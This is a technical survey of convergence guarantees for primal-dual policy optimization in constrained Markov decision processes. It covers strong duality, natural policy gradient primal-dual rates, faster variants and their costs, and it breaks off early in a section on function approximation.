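# Convergence guarantees for primal-dual policy optimization under function approximation

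## The constrained problem and what a convergence guarantee states

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward, and gradually changes its rule for picking actions (its policy) to increase the total reward. Many tasks also require a second quantity to stay above a minimum. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network controller that maximizes throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. Primal-dual policy optimization handles such tasks by multiplying the second quantity by an adjustable weight and training the policy to maximize the reward plus this weighted quantity. During training, the weight increases when the second quantity is below its minimum and decreases when it is above.

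Much of the recipe's appeal is that it is easy to implement. Whether it converges to the best policy that respects the floor, and in how many steps, depends heavily on the kind of policy and on how one defines convergence.

### The model and its Lagrangian

The usual formal setting is the discounted constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, set it up as follows. There is a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Taking action a in state s moves the agent to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward r(s, a) and a utility g(s, a), both between 0 and 1. The first state comes from a distribution ρ. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every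 state, and its reward value from state s is

V_r^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The utility value V_g^π(s) is the same sum with g in place of r. Written without a state, V_r^π and V_g^π stand for the averages over the starting distribution ρ. All these values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The problem is then to

maximize V_r^π over all policies π, subject to V_g^π ≥ b,

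where b is the threshold. (Papers that speak of a cost to keep below a limit pose the same problem with the sign flipped.) The constraint concerns an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce single episodes with much lower utility.

Every proof also uses two other quantities. The state-action value Q_r^π(s, a) is the expected total when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The advantage A_r^π(s, a) = Q_r^π(s, a) − V_r^π(s) measures how much better that first action is than the policy's average behaviour in state s.

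The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V_r^π + λ (V_g^π − b).

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the weight on utility. For a fixed λ, maximizing L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r + λg, which makes the approach attractive. The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies. D(λ) is at least V_r*, the reward value of the best policy π* that meets the constraint, because the maximum is taken over a set that includes π*, and the term λ(V_g − b) is nonnegative for π*. A multiplier λ* that minimizes D gives the tightest upper bound on V_r*. If the minimum of D equals V_r*, strong duality holds; otherwise there is a duality gap.

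To climb the Lagrangian with a policy that has adjustable parameters θ, one uses the policy gradient:

∇_θ L = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_L(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ], with A_L = A_r + λ A_g.

The expectation is over the discounted distribution of states that the current policy visits and the actions the policy takes in them. The update raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage.

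### Why duality holds for a nonconcave problem

Gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum of a concave function, but the value of a policy is not concave in the policy. Ding and colleagues prove this with a small constructed MDP, and an even smaller one shows why. Suppose the agent first decides whether to open a door and then, if it does, whether to pick up a coin worth 1. Let p and q be the probabilities of opening the door and picking up the coin, so the value is γpq. The policy that always does both earns γ and the policy that never does either earns 0, but the policy halfway between them, with p = q = 1/2, earns only γ/4. If the value were concave, the halfway policy would earn at least the average of the other two, γ/2.

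The set of policies that meet a constraint can be nonconvex in the same way. Suppose staying outside and picking up the coin each earn a utility of 1, with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8. The two extreme policies have utility values of 0.9 and 1, so both meet the constraint. The halfway policy has a utility value of 0.725, so it does not.

The difficulty disappears under a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair,

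ν(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

and the value is linear in it: (1−γ) V_r^π is the sum of ν(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs. The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works out which measures ν can occur. They are exactly the nonnegative ones for which the weight on each state s equals the inflow,

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

These are finitely many linear equations, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, and the constrained problem becomes a linear program. Dividing ν(s, a) by the total weight on state s gives the policy corresponding to ν.

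In the door example, averaging the occupancy measures of the two extreme policies gives a policy that opens the door half the time. Only one of the extreme policies ever goes through the door, and it always takes the coin, so the mixed policy also always takes the coin once it is through. Its value is γ/2, the average of the two policies' values. Unlike averaging action probabilities, averaging occupancy measures always gives a policy whose value is the average of the original values.

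One can solve the linear program directly when the table is small and the transition probabilities are known. Policy gradient methods are for cases where the agent learns from simulation or the table is too large to write down. Randomization is also essential, because the same essay shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, while for stochastic policies it only requires checking whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

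Strong duality follows from the convexity of this set. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, base the proof on what happens when the threshold moves. Let v(τ) be the best reward value attainable when the utility value has to reach b + τ. Take two thresholds and the best policy for each, and mix their occupancy measures. The resulting policy earns the mixture of the two reward values, and its utility reaches at least the mixture of the two thresholds. So v is concave. The Slater condition now enters: some policy π̄ exceeds the threshold by a slack ξ > 0, that is, V_g^π̄ ≥ b + ξ. This makes v finite on both sides of τ = 0, and a concave function has a supporting line of finite slope at such a point. Since v can only fall as the threshold rises, the slope is −λ* for some λ* ≥ 0:

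v(τ) ≤ V_r* − λ* τ for every τ.

Paternain and colleagues finish by citing a general theorem, but the remaining steps are short. Any policy π meets the threshold b + τ for τ = V_g^π − b, so

V_r^π ≤ V_r* − λ* (V_g^π − b).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ V_r* for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ V_r*. Since D is never below V_r*, D(λ*) = V_r*.

The argument needs every mixture to belong to some policy in the class, which can fail if the class is restricted. For instance, *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set.

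The Slater policy also limits how large the optimal multiplier can be. By strong duality, and because π̄ is one candidate in the maximum that defines D,

V_r* = D(λ*) ≥ V_r^π̄ + λ* (V_g^π̄ − b) ≥ V_r^π̄ + λ* ξ,

and therefore

λ* ≤ (V_r* − V_r^π̄) / ξ.

Values never exceed 1/(1−γ), so λ* is at most 1/((1−γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 for a slack of ξ = 1 and 1,000 for ξ = 0.1. In the tabular case, linear programming duality makes the duality gap zero for any feasible problem, even without slack, so the Slater condition contributes only the bound on λ*.

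Ding and colleagues use it to keep the multiplier between 0 and 2/((1−γ)ξ) during training. The factor 2 lets them bound the constraint violation on its own. Their proofs first show that the reward shortfall V_r* − V_r^π plus C times the violation is at most some small δ. A policy that breaks the constraint can have a higher reward than π*, which makes the shortfall negative and could offset a large violation. But the inequality for V_r^π above limits this excess reward to at most λ* x for a policy that falls short of the threshold by x. If C is at least 2λ*, the excess can cancel at most half of Cx, so the violation x is at most 2δ/C.

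### Two arms

Consider a problem with one state, two actions (arms) and γ = 0, so that only the immediate outcome counts. Arm 1 gives reward 1 and utility 0, and arm 2 gives reward 0 and utility 1. A policy is a number p, the probability of choosing arm 1, so V_r = p and V_g = 1 − p. With threshold b = 0.5, the constraint V_g ≥ b means p ≤ 0.5. Reward grows with p, so the optimal policy plays each arm half the time and earns V_r* = 0.5.

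The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p + λ (1 − p − 0.5) = (1 − λ) p + λ/2.

The maximizer is p = 1 for λ below 1, which gives D(λ) = 1 − λ/2, and p = 0 for λ above 1, which gives D(λ) = λ/2. The two branches meet at λ* = 1, where D = 0.5 = V_r*, as strong duality requires. Always playing arm 2 is a Slater policy with slack ξ = 0.5 and reward 0, so the bound on the multiplier is (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = 1, equal to λ*. The looser bound 1/((1−γ)ξ) is 2, and the training interval of Ding and colleagues would run from 0 to 4.

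At the optimal multiplier λ* = 1, the term with p vanishes and L = 0.5 whatever p is. Every policy therefore maximizes the Lagrangian, including the one that always plays arm 1 and misses the threshold by 0.5, so knowing λ* does not help in choosing a policy. λ* also does not depend on the threshold. Lu and colleagues run an experiment on the same two arms with b = 0.7, where the optimum plays arm 1 with probability 0.3, and λ* is again 1.

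*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much as possible at a base. When both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to be at the base half the time. When the larger multiplier exceeds 1, the best response is to stay at its site forever. Neither policy satisfies the constraints, and when both multipliers equal 1, all policies tie. The paper's general result is that the optimal policies are a subset, often a proper one, of the Lagrangian maximizers at λ*. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so whenever the constrained optimum has to randomize, the maximizers must also include a deterministic policy that does not solve the constrained problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*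 (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) explains that convex MDPs, a family that includes constrained ones, do not reduce to maximizing one fixed reward function.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Any strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited. In the two-arm example, p = 0.8 is a best response to λ = 1, but it gives a utility value of 0.2, which pushes the multiplier up. Only p = 0.5 keeps the multiplier unchanged. A theorem about the multiplier is therefore not enough. As *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) notes, minimizing the dual function yields a bound on the dual, while the user wants a bound on the policy's reward and constraint violation.

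### Policy classes and the natural gradient

Nearly everything one can prove depends on how the parameters θ produce a policy. The simplest class, tabular softmax, has one score for each state-action pair, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its score. A grid world with 21 states and 4 actions, one of the test problems of Lu and colleagues, needs 84 scores. The class can approximate every stochastic policy arbitrarily closely, so strong duality carries over to it in the limit.

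Log-linear policies also use a softmax, but compute the score as θ · φ(s, a), a weighted sum of d features. When d is far smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the class may not contain the optimal policy. General smooth policies can have any form, provided the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) is Lipschitz in θ, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. Practitioners mostly use neural networks. Theorists usually treat these as general smooth policies, but whether a given network meets the conditions needs a separate check.

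The method at the centre of this literature is the natural policy gradient primal-dual method of Ding and colleagues, NPG-PD for short. At each step it updates

θ ← θ + η₁ F(θ)† ∇_θ L(π_θ, λ) and λ ← Proj[ λ − η₂ (V_g − b) ],

where η₁ and η₂ are step sizes and Proj puts the multiplier back into its interval. F(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇ log π_θ times its own transpose over the states and actions of the current policy, and † denotes the pseudoinverse. The matrix F records how strongly a small change in each parameter changes the action probabilities. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step depend on the change in behaviour, and much less on how the parameters happen to encode it.

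In the two-armed example with softmax scores, the ordinary gradient of L carries a factor p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 that factor is about 0.001, so a policy that almost never plays the rewarding arm learns very slowly, even when the multiplier is 0 and the constraint adds no penalty. The Fisher matrix contains the same factor, so the two cancel under the natural gradient, and the difference between the two scores changes by η₁(1 − λ) per step, whatever p is. The multiplier changes by η₂(p − 0.5) per step. The only fixed point with 0 < p < 1 is the solution, p = 0.5 and λ = 1, although the iterates may circle it instead of converging.

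### How to read a guarantee

The oldest results about such methods are weak. Under an asymptotic guarantee, the iterates converge eventually, with no bound on the time. Under a local guarantee, they approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but the example with p = 0.001 shows that a bad policy can be nearly stationary. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe convergence to a stationary point as the folklore guarantee even for policy gradients without constraints. For constrained problems, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, found only local or asymptotic guarantees for earlier Lagrangian methods, and claimed the first non-asymptotic guarantee for primal-dual policy methods in the infinite-horizon discounted setting.

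A non-asymptotic, global guarantee bounds two numbers after T updates. Write V_r^(t) and V_g^(t) for the values of the policy at step t. The average optimality gap and the average constraint violation are

(1/T) Σ_t (V_r* − V_r^(t)) and max(0, (1/T) Σ_t (b − V_g^(t))),

and the theorem says that both are at most ε. One has to look at them together, since a small or negative gap is worthless if the policies got there by ignoring the constraint. It also pays to compare ε with the scale of the values: an error of 1 is small when values run up to 100, and vacuous for the two arms.

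In the second expression, the maximum is outside the sum, so slack at one step can offset a violation at another. Suppose a run on the two arms alternates between a policy that always plays arm 1 and one that always plays arm 2. The average reward and average utility are both 0.5, so the gap and the violation are both zero. But half of the policies miss the threshold by 0.5, and the other half earn no reward.

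The bound does apply to one policy that a user could deploy, the mixture policy, which draws one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout. Lu and colleagues point out that this requires storing every policy from training, and that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, so the drawn policy may violate it badly. Averaging the parameters instead does not solve this, because the value of the policy with averaged parameters is in general not the average of the policies' values. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier during deployment. They show, for long-run average rewards, that the resulting trajectory satisfies the constraints with probability one and comes close to the optimal reward. Their guarantee covers the process as a whole, and none of the individual policies has to be good. A last-iterate guarantee is stronger than any of these because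 it bounds the optimality gap and constraint violation of the final policy itself.

Convergence rates are given as iteration complexity or sample complexity. Iteration complexity counts policy updates, often assuming that exact gradients are available. If the error shrinks like 1/√T, reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, so halving the error takes four times as many. Sample complexity counts the trajectories the agent must generate to estimate the gradients from experience. For NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues give 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ trajectories. Ignoring constants, that is 100 updates and 10,000 trajectories at ε = 0.1, and 10,000 updates and 100 million trajectories at ε = 0.01. Some methods also solve a whole inner problem before each multiplier update, so counting only multiplier updates understates the computation they need. Lu and colleagues therefore count policy gradient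 evaluations when they compare rates.

Once the policy class is restricted, most theorems hold only "up to an approximation error". The bound then has the form C/√T + ε_fa, and the second term does not shrink with more training. If values run up to 100 and ε_fa is 5, no number of updates will bring the guaranteed error below 5, though the policies may do better. For unconstrained problems, Agarwal and colleagues split this term into two parts, measuring error against the optimal policy even when the class does not contain it. One part comes from fitting values to finite data and shrinks as the data grow. The other comes from what the class cannot represent, and more data will not remove it.

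## Tabular softmax policies with exact gradients

When the policy has one score per state-action pair and NPG-PD uses exact values, its average optimality gap and constraint violation after T iterations both shrink at a rate of 1/√T. The constants do not grow with the number of states or actions, and the guarantees hold for any starting distribution. The proof by Ding and colleagues relies heavily on the natural gradient's simple form for this policy class.

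### The update in closed form

Let d(s) be the discounted share of time the current policy spends in state s. For softmax scores, the policy gradient has the entries

∂L/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1−γ) · d(s) π(a | s) A_L(s, a),

where A_L = A_r + λA_g is the combined advantage. A state the policy rarely visits gets a small gradient, however bad the policy is there. The Fisher matrix has a separate block for each state, and multiplying it by a vector w gives

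d(s) π(a | s) [ w(s, a) − Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s) w(s, a′) ].

Now put w = A_L/(1−γ). Advantages average to zero under the policy in every state, so the sum in the brackets vanishes and what remains is exactly the gradient. The natural gradient direction is therefore A_L/(1−γ), and d(s) has dropped out because it multiplies both the gradient and the Fisher matrix. (The pseudoinverse can return a vector that differs from this one by a constant in each state, but adding a constant to all the scores of a state does not change a softmax policy.) The policy step becomes

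θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η₁/(1−γ) · A_L(s, a),

or, written in probabilities,

π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) exp( η₁ A_L(s, a)/(1−γ) ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights update from online learning, in which a learner multiplies the weight of each option by the exponential of its latest payoff. Here the payoffs are advantages, which change as the policy changes.

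Suppose γ = 0.9 and a state has two equally likely actions. The reward and utility advantages are 0.1 and −0.2 for the first action, and −0.1 and 0.2 for the second. With η₁ = 2 log 2, the value the theorem prescribes for two actions, one step at λ = 0 raises the probability of the first action from 0.5 to 0.94. At λ = 1 the same step lowers it to 0.06. At λ = 0.5 the reward advantage and the weighted utility advantage cancel, so the probability stays at 0.5.

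### Why reward and utility can both get worse

The main tool for comparing two policies is the performance difference lemma. For any policies π and π′,

V^π − V^π′ = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A^π′(s, a) ],

where the states and actions come from π and the advantages belong to π′. The lemma holds for reward, for utility, and for any weighted sum of them.

Solving the multiplicative update for the advantage gives

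A_L(s, a) = (1−γ)/η₁ · [ log( π_new(a | s)/π(a | s) ) + log Z(s) ].

Insert this into the lemma, with the new policy as π and the old one as π′. The logarithm of the ratio then averages to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old action probabilities, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative. The term log Z(s) is not negative either, because Z(s) is an average of exponentials whose exponents average to zero. So for every starting distribution μ,

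[V_r^(t+1)(μ) − V_r^(t)(μ)] + λ^(t) [V_g^(t+1)(μ) − V_g^(t)(μ)] ≥ (1−γ)/η₁ · E_{s∼μ}[ log Z(s) ] ≥ 0.

Each step improves the sum of reward and λ^(t) times utility. Reward can fall if utility rises enough to make up for it, and vice versa. The weight λ^(t) changes at the next step, so even the sum does not increase steadily towards a fixed target.

In the two-armed problem with T = 10,000, the theorem prescribes η₁ ≈ 1.39 and η₂ = 0.02. The multiplier starts at 0, so within a few steps the policy plays arm 1 almost all the time, and reward rises while utility falls. The multiplier then grows by about 0.01 per step and passes its optimal value of 1 after roughly 100 steps. By then the score of arm 1 is so far ahead that arm 2 takes another 100 steps to catch up, while the multiplier rises to about 2. The process then reverses. Each cycle takes about 400 steps, and the cycles persist. After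 10,000 steps the average reward and average utility are both within about 0.01 of 0.5, although hardly any individual policy is close to the solution. Lu and colleagues obtain guarantees for the final policy from other schemes, beginning with dual descent.

### The theorem and its proof

Ding and colleagues start from uniform action probabilities and λ = 0, fix the number of steps T, and set η₁ = 2 log|A| and η₂ = 2(1−γ)/√T, where |A| is the number of actions. The multiplier stays between 0 and 2/((1−γ)ξ). Then

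average optimality gap ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)² √T),

average constraint violation ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)² √T).

The proof begins by comparing each policy with the optimal one. Put π* and π^(t) into the performance difference lemma and replace the advantage by the expression above. The result is

(V_r* − V_r^(t)) + λ^(t) (V_g* − V_g^(t)) = 1/η₁ · E_{s∼d*}[ KL(π*‖π^(t)) − KL(π*‖π^(t+1)) + log Z^(t)(s) ],

where d* is the state distribution of the optimal policy. Summed over all steps, the KL terms telescope: everything cancels except the first divergence and the last. The first is at most log|A| because the initial policy is uniform, and the last only helps.

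That leaves the log Z terms, averaged over states that the optimal policy visits and the current policy may hardly ever see. In most analyses of policy gradients, this is where a penalty for the mismatch between the two distributions comes in. Here the one-step inequality holds for every starting distribution, so one can take μ = d*. It then bounds each log Z term by a change in reward plus λ^(t) times a change in utility. The reward changes telescope to at most 1/(1−γ). The utility changes would telescope too if their weights were constant. The weight moves by at most η₂/(1−γ) per step, so the leftover after T steps is at most 2η₂T/(1−γ)². Collecting the pieces gives

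(1/T) Σ_t [ (V_r* − V_r^(t)) + λ^(t) (V_g* − V_g^(t)) ] ≤ log|A|/(η₁T) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1−γ)³.

This bounds the error in the Lagrangian. To get the reward gap alone, one has to rule out that the utility terms are very negative and hide a large gap. They could only be very negative if the policies had a lot of slack while the multiplier was large, but slack pushes the multiplier down. Squaring the multiplier update and summing makes this exact:

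0 ≤ (λ^(T))² ≤ 2η₂ Σ_t λ^(t) (b − V_g^(t)) + η₂² T/(1−γ)².

Since V_g* ≥ b, the average of λ^(t)(V_g* − V_g^(t)) is at least −η₂/(2(1−γ)²). Combining this with the Lagrangian bound and substituting the step sizes gives a gap of at most 6.5/((1−γ)²√T), with the 6.5 rounded up to 7 in the theorem. The moving weights contribute 4 of the 6.5, the largest share.

For the violation, the proof follows the squared distance from the multiplier to a fixed comparison value λ instead of to zero. The same expansion yields

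(1/T) Σ_t (V_g^(t) − b)(λ^(t) − λ) ≤ λ²/(2η₂T) + η₂/(2(1−γ)²).

Adding this to the Lagrangian bound cancels the products with λ^(t), so the average reward gap plus λ times the average shortfall in utility is at most δ, the sum of the two right-hand sides. If the average shortfall is positive, we take λ = 2/((1−γ)ξ), the upper end of the interval. This is at least twice the optimal multiplier, so the argument about excess reward applies and the violation is at most 2δ/λ = (1−γ)ξδ.

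That argument concerns a single policy, while the bound is on an average over T policies. Averaging their occupancy measures gives one policy with exactly the average reward and utility, so the argument can be applied to that policy. This step uses the same convexity that underlies strong duality.

The 2/ξ in the violation bound can be traced to the term λ²/(2η₂T), which equals 1/((1−γ)³ξ²√T) for the chosen λ. Multiplying by (1−γ)ξ leaves one factor of 1/ξ. A small slack allows a large optimal multiplier, which takes many steps of size η₂ to reach. A larger η₂ would reduce the number of steps, but other terms of the bound grow in proportion to η₂, and the choice of 1/√T balances the two effects.

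### Putting numbers in

At γ = 0.9, values can reach 10 and the gap bound is 700/√T. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1, a tenth of the maximum value, takes 490,000 updates, each with exact advantages. At γ = 0.99, the same relative accuracy takes 49 million. For the two arms, where γ = 0 and ξ = 0.5, the bounds after 10,000 updates are 0.07 for the gap and 0.06 for the violation. After 100 updates they are 0.7 and 0.6, which are larger than any gap or violation these two arms can produce.

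At γ = 0.9, the violation bound is 600/√T for ξ = 1 and 2,040/√T for ξ = 0.1. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 1 therefore takes 360,000 steps with ξ = 1 and about 4.2 million with ξ = 0.1. A slack of ξ = 5 also gives 2,040/√T, because the numerator contains 4ξ. This is harmless in practice, since a policy with slack 5 also has slack 0.7, and running the method with ξ = 0.7 lowers the bound to about 566/√T.

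None of these update counts depends on the table size, but the computation per update does. Each update requires evaluating the current policy in every state, which means solving a linear system with one equation per state, once for reward and once for utility.

### The same scheme with plain gradients

Ding and colleagues also analyse the older version of the method, which takes ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities and projects the result back onto valid distributions. Their bound for both the gap and the violation is a constant times

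|S| |A| · M² / ((1−γ)⁶ T^{1/4}),

where |S| is the number of states and M is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visits to a state and that state's probability under ρ. The starting distribution must give every state positive probability, and the first policy must already earn at least V_r*. One can meet the last condition by solving the problem without its constraint beforehand, since the unconstrained optimum earns at least as much as π*, but that is a full reinforcement learning problem in itself.

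The exponent 1/4 comes from balancing two changes to x, the suitably scaled current error in the Lagrangian. A gradient step reduces x by an amount proportional to x², so progress slows as x shrinks. Each multiplier update adds an error of order 1/√T. The two changes balance when x² is of order 1/√T, so x is of order T^{−1/4}. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times for NPG-PD.

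The other factors come from the states. An ordinary gradient step is small in states the current policy rarely visits, so the proof has to divide by visit frequencies, which introduces the factor M². For a grid world with 21 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform start, suppose the optimal policy spends half its time in one state. Then M is at least 10.5, and even with the leading constant set to 1, the bound requires more than 10³⁹ updates to guarantee a gap of 1. This figure comes from an upper bound in one proof. Ding and colleagues have not shown that the plain method is actually this slow, and they leave a less restrictive rate to future work.

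### Tightening the constraint

An average violation that shrinks like 1/√T is still positive at any finite T. Training against a stricter threshold b + δ removes it. If the bound guarantees that the average utility falls short of b + δ by at most δ, then the average utility is at least b.

Raising the threshold to b + δ lowers the optimal reward by at most δ/(ξ(1−γ)). Mixing the occupancy measures of π* and the Slater policy with weights 1 − δ/ξ and δ/ξ gives a policy whose utility is at least b + δ and whose reward is at most that far below V_r*. The best policy under the stricter threshold does at least as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that a δ of order ε gives zero average violation and an average gap of order ε after about 1/ε² updates, as long as ε is below ξ/2. The slack shrinks to ξ − δ in the tightened problem, so the interval for the multiplier has to be longer.

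With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the remaining slack is 0.9 and the violation bound is about 582/√T, which falls to 0.1 after 34 million updates. At that point the optimization error in reward is at most 0.12, while the stricter threshold may lower the reward by up to 1. Most of the bound on lost reward therefore comes from the stricter threshold. The guarantee also still applies only to averages, and on the two arms a tightened run still stays below the threshold for long stretches.

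### Faster rates and what they cost

Without a constraint, natural policy gradient methods converge at a rate of 1/T, so the slower rate comes from the multiplier. The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of finitely many straight lines, one for each deterministic policy. In the two-armed example, D has a kink at λ = 1. Its slope has size 1/2 on both sides, however close λ is to 1, so the multiplier overshoots unless its steps are small. In general, a subgradient method on functions of this kind cannot converge faster than 1/√T. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses this lower bound to argue that its own method is unlikely to achieve a better rate.

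The lower bound applies to methods that take plain subgradient steps on D, and two groups found methods that avoid it. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) achieves a rate of log(T)/T for both the average gap and the average violation with policy mirror descent-primal dual (PMD-PD). Its policy step replaces the usual weight on utility, λ, with λ + η′(b − V_g), where η′ is the step size of the multiplier and V_g is the utility of the latest policy. A violation therefore raises the weight immediately, before it has accumulated in the multiplier. The multiplier update has a matching lower limit that keeps this adjusted weight nonnegative, and it has no upper limit, so the user does not need to know ξ.

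The other change in PMD-PD is an inner loop that takes many natural gradient steps before each multiplier update. These steps maximize the reward plus the weighted utility, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy. Because the penalty's reference point moves with the policy, the method converges to the solution of the original problem. More common forms of regularization pull the policy towards uniform randomness, which leaves a permanent bias.

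Liu and colleagues' bound on the gap for PMD-PD, counted in policy updates, grows like 1/(1−γ)⁵, versus 1/(1−γ)² for NPG-PD. Which bound is smaller at a given accuracy depends on the settings. With γ = 0.9, one constraint, four actions and η′ = 0.1, a gap of 1 requires 2,254 multiplier updates with about 130 policy updates each, or roughly 300,000 policy updates in total, compared with 490,000 for NPG-PD. With η′ = 1, which the theorem also allows, the total is about 3.7 million. PMD-PD has a clear advantage at higher accuracy. For a gap of 0.1 and η′ = 0.1, it needs about 3.5 million policy updates, compared with 49 million for NPG-PD.

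Liu and colleagues tested the methods on a random constrained MDP with 20 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.8. On logarithmic axes, the gap of NPG-PD fell with a slope of about −0.5 and that of PMD-PD with a slope between −0.9 and −1, much as the theory predicts. They also ran CRPO, a method without a multiplier that improves utility while the constraint is violated and reward otherwise. It became feasible quickly, but its reward gap closed at the slower rate of NPG-PD. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists a 1/√T rate for both CRPO and tabular NPG-PD. In the experiment, PMD-PD took a single policy step per multiplier update, while the theorem would require at least 60 for a run with 1,000 multiplier updates. The result, which comes from only one small problem, is thus evidence for the adjusted weight and a hint that the inner loop may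 matter more to the proof than to the method.

*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2021) smooths out the kink instead. It adds an entropy bonus with weight τ to the Lagrangian, which rewards random policies, and a quadratic term in the multiplier with weight μ. The entropy bonus makes the best policy for each λ unique and lets it change gradually with λ, so the dual function becomes smooth. The quadratic term makes the dual function strongly convex, so it curves upwards everywhere. To keep the bias from these terms below ε, both weights have to be of order ε. The ratio of the largest to the smallest possible curvature is then of order 1/ε², and plain gradient descent on the multiplier would take about 1/ε² steps, no better than before. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method takes only about the square root of that many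 steps, which is 1/ε up to logarithmic factors.

Each of those steps calls a solver for an entropy-regularized MDP. The output is a single policy constructed from a weighted average of the occupancy measures of all the iterates, so a user has to compute every one of those measures. The proof also assumes uniform ergodicity, meaning that the agent forgets its starting state at a geometric rate. Li and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy, because an entropy-regularized policy plays every action with positive probability. Liu and colleagues object that it generally fails in problems where the agent should avoid unsafe states altogether. Their objection is reasonable, because a task with two different states that the agent can never leave, such as a success and a crash, violates the assumption under every policy.

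*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, which also smooths the dual function with entropy, achieves a 1/T rate only for the regularized problem. Liu and colleagues note that its rate for the original problem is again 1/√T. Ding and colleagues add that methods with an inner loop often require more computation and are harder to tune.

### What the tabular theorem takes as given

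The step size η₂ = 2(1−γ)/√T requires choosing T before training. If one keeps η₂ constant and trains longer, the terms proportional to η₂ stay in the bound and the guarantee stops improving. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* reports that a closely related method behaves the same way, converging to a neighbourhood of the optimum with constant steps. Steps that decrease like 1/√m, where m counts the updates, remove the need to fix T and add only a logarithmic factor, giving a rate of log(T)/√T.

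The user also has to supply a lower bound on ξ. A value that is too small only weakens the guarantee, but one that is too large can make the method fail completely. For example, if arm 2 in the two-arm problem instead has a utility of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, the true slack is 0.1 and the optimal multiplier is 5. A user who assumes a slack of 0.5 confines the multiplier to the interval from 0 to 4. Arm 1 then always looks better, so the multiplier gets stuck at 4 and the policy settles on arm 1, which has no utility.

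Computing exact advantages in the tabular setting requires the transition probabilities, which are already enough to solve the linear program. The theorem is therefore mainly useful as a baseline for what the method achieves when nothing has to be estimated.

The proof also uses the completeness of the policy class to establish strong duality, to average occupancy measures, and to make the scores follow the combined advantage exactly in every state. This exact match removes the state distribution from the update. With fewer parameters than state-action pairs, the natural gradient step is only a least-squares fit to the advantage, and the quality of that fit depends on which states the current policy visits.

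## Function approximation and the errors it leaves in the bound

Ding and colleagues (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2025) obtain a convergence rate of 1/√T, up to an approximation error, even when the policy can follow the advantage only approximately. That error depends on how accurate a fit made on the current policy's states is on the states the optimal policy visits.

### The natural gradient as a least-squares fit

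The vector ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is called the score function. If the parameters move a small distance in a direction w, the log-probability of action a in state s changes in proportion to w · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s). Ideally it would change in proportion to the advantage. A reasonable choice of w therefore minimizes the squared difference

E(w) = E[ ( A_L(s, a) − w · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) )² ],

where the expectation is over the states and actions of the current policy. The literature calls E(w) the compatible function approximation error. Setting its derivative to zero gives

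F(θ) w = E[ A_L(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ] = (1−γ) ∇_θ L,

because the Fisher matrix F(θ) is the average of the score function times its own transpose. The solution w = (1−γ) F(θ)† ∇_θ L is the natural gradient multiplied by 1−γ, so the policy step of NPG-PD is

θ ← θ + η₁/(1−γ) · w.

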